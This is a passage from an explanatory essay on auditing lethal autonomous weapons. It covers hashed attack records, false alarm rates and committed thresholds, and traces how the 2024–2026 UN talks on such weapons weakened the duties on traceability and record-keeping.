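| There is no hash for the attack | The drone lost its radio link, or the army didn't record the attack |
| The record doesn't match its hash | Someone changed the record afterwards |
| The record names version 6 | The army used settings that it had already retired |
| The program gives the image a score of 88 | The drone used a different program, or someone entered a false score before the glass box stored the hash |
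| The program gives the image a score of 94 | The drone followed its approved settings and attacked a bus |

In the last case, the army applied the approved threshold and nobody changed it, but people on a bus died. The inquiry then has to determine whether the recognition program was good enough, which it can't do from one attack.

The other records can help only if the army kept the right ones. Suppose that drones with version 7 made 400 attacks and six of them hit civilian vehicles. Then 1.5% of the attacks were mistakes, but the false alarm rate is the share of civilian vehicles that the drones attacked. If the drones scored 20,000 civilian vehicles in all, that rate was 0.03%. The army should therefore also store a count and a random sample of the objects that the drones left alone. The sample might also reveal misses.

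Waiting until September keeps the number 92 from the enemy while it is still useful. Replacing the recognition program at the same time makes the number less useful to them. If the old and new programs are similar, some camouflage that worked against the old one might still work against the new one, so the inquiry should keep the details confidential.

An army could avoid an inquiry by never retiring version 7, so the rules would need a deadline, perhaps the year or so that Altmann suggests. If the threshold were still in use by then, the army could keep it secret and prove in zero knowledge that the stored image scored at least as high as the committed threshold.

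Auditing is weakest when a drone loses its radio link. Armies want drones that can work without contact where the enemy jams communications, and if such a drone destroys itself, its record is destroyed too. The rules could allow a certain share of records to be missing, but a dishonest army would try to make the records of its worst attacks part of that share.

### What the treaty talks decided

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a few can block what most want. A Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement.

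The December 2025 draft of the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) includes several duties relevant to an auditor. States "should" test weapons, including with realistic simulations, and review any change that significantly affects how a weapon selects targets. Lowering a threshold from 92 to 82 would presumably be such a change. States "must" also have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may have broken the laws of war. But the draft doesn't require states to record each attack or admit outside inspectors, and it only encourages them to share their legal review practices voluntarily.

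The section on testing and reviews describes its duties as additional to states' legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a March statement to the group by a campaign for a binding treaty, called for removing that wording.

At the group's last session, which ended in early September 2026, the chair removed a paragraph that covered manufacturing, among other things. An automatic transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records his difficulty in choosing between "shall", which some delegations rejected because it sounded like a treaty, and "should", which risked weakening existing duties.

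According to another United Nations transcript, a revised draft also mentioned predictability, explainability and traceability, which Mexico's delegate welcomed as a basis for human control and accountability. A duty to keep records would have fit naturally under traceability. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report dropped all three terms, along with reliability and the references to design and development, and Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weaker wording. The final report still affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement.

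Before the group adopted the report, Turkey said for the record that the report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data (United Nations transcript of the final evening). This is one state's interpretation, but it supports Gubrud and Altmann's view that software inspection would meet strong resistance. Sharing a hash or a cryptographic commitment would not reveal the source code or training data.

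The report also describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and other technology that operate together and are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the parts need not form a fixed unit. One sensor might find a target, a distant computer might confirm it and a nearby drone might attack it, and the combination might change from one attack to the next. An auditor who examined only the drone could miss the threshold, because the distant computer might be the part that applies it. The record of each attack should therefore identify every component that helped choose the target.

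The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on rules, but the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others. Government experts will now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The month before the conference, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate an instrument in a committee of the UN General Assembly.

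The decision set up further talks, so any international rules on testing, records and verification are still to come. The prospects for outside checks are poor. According to a news report, procedural disagreements even kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing convention.

States could start without a treaty. Altmann suggests that, to build confidence, a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes of attack records and confirm on request that a recording is authentic. A parliament could also require its army to deposit a commitment to each threshold version with a national auditor. The deposit would reveal nothing to the enemy and wouldn't need consent from Russia or any other state.
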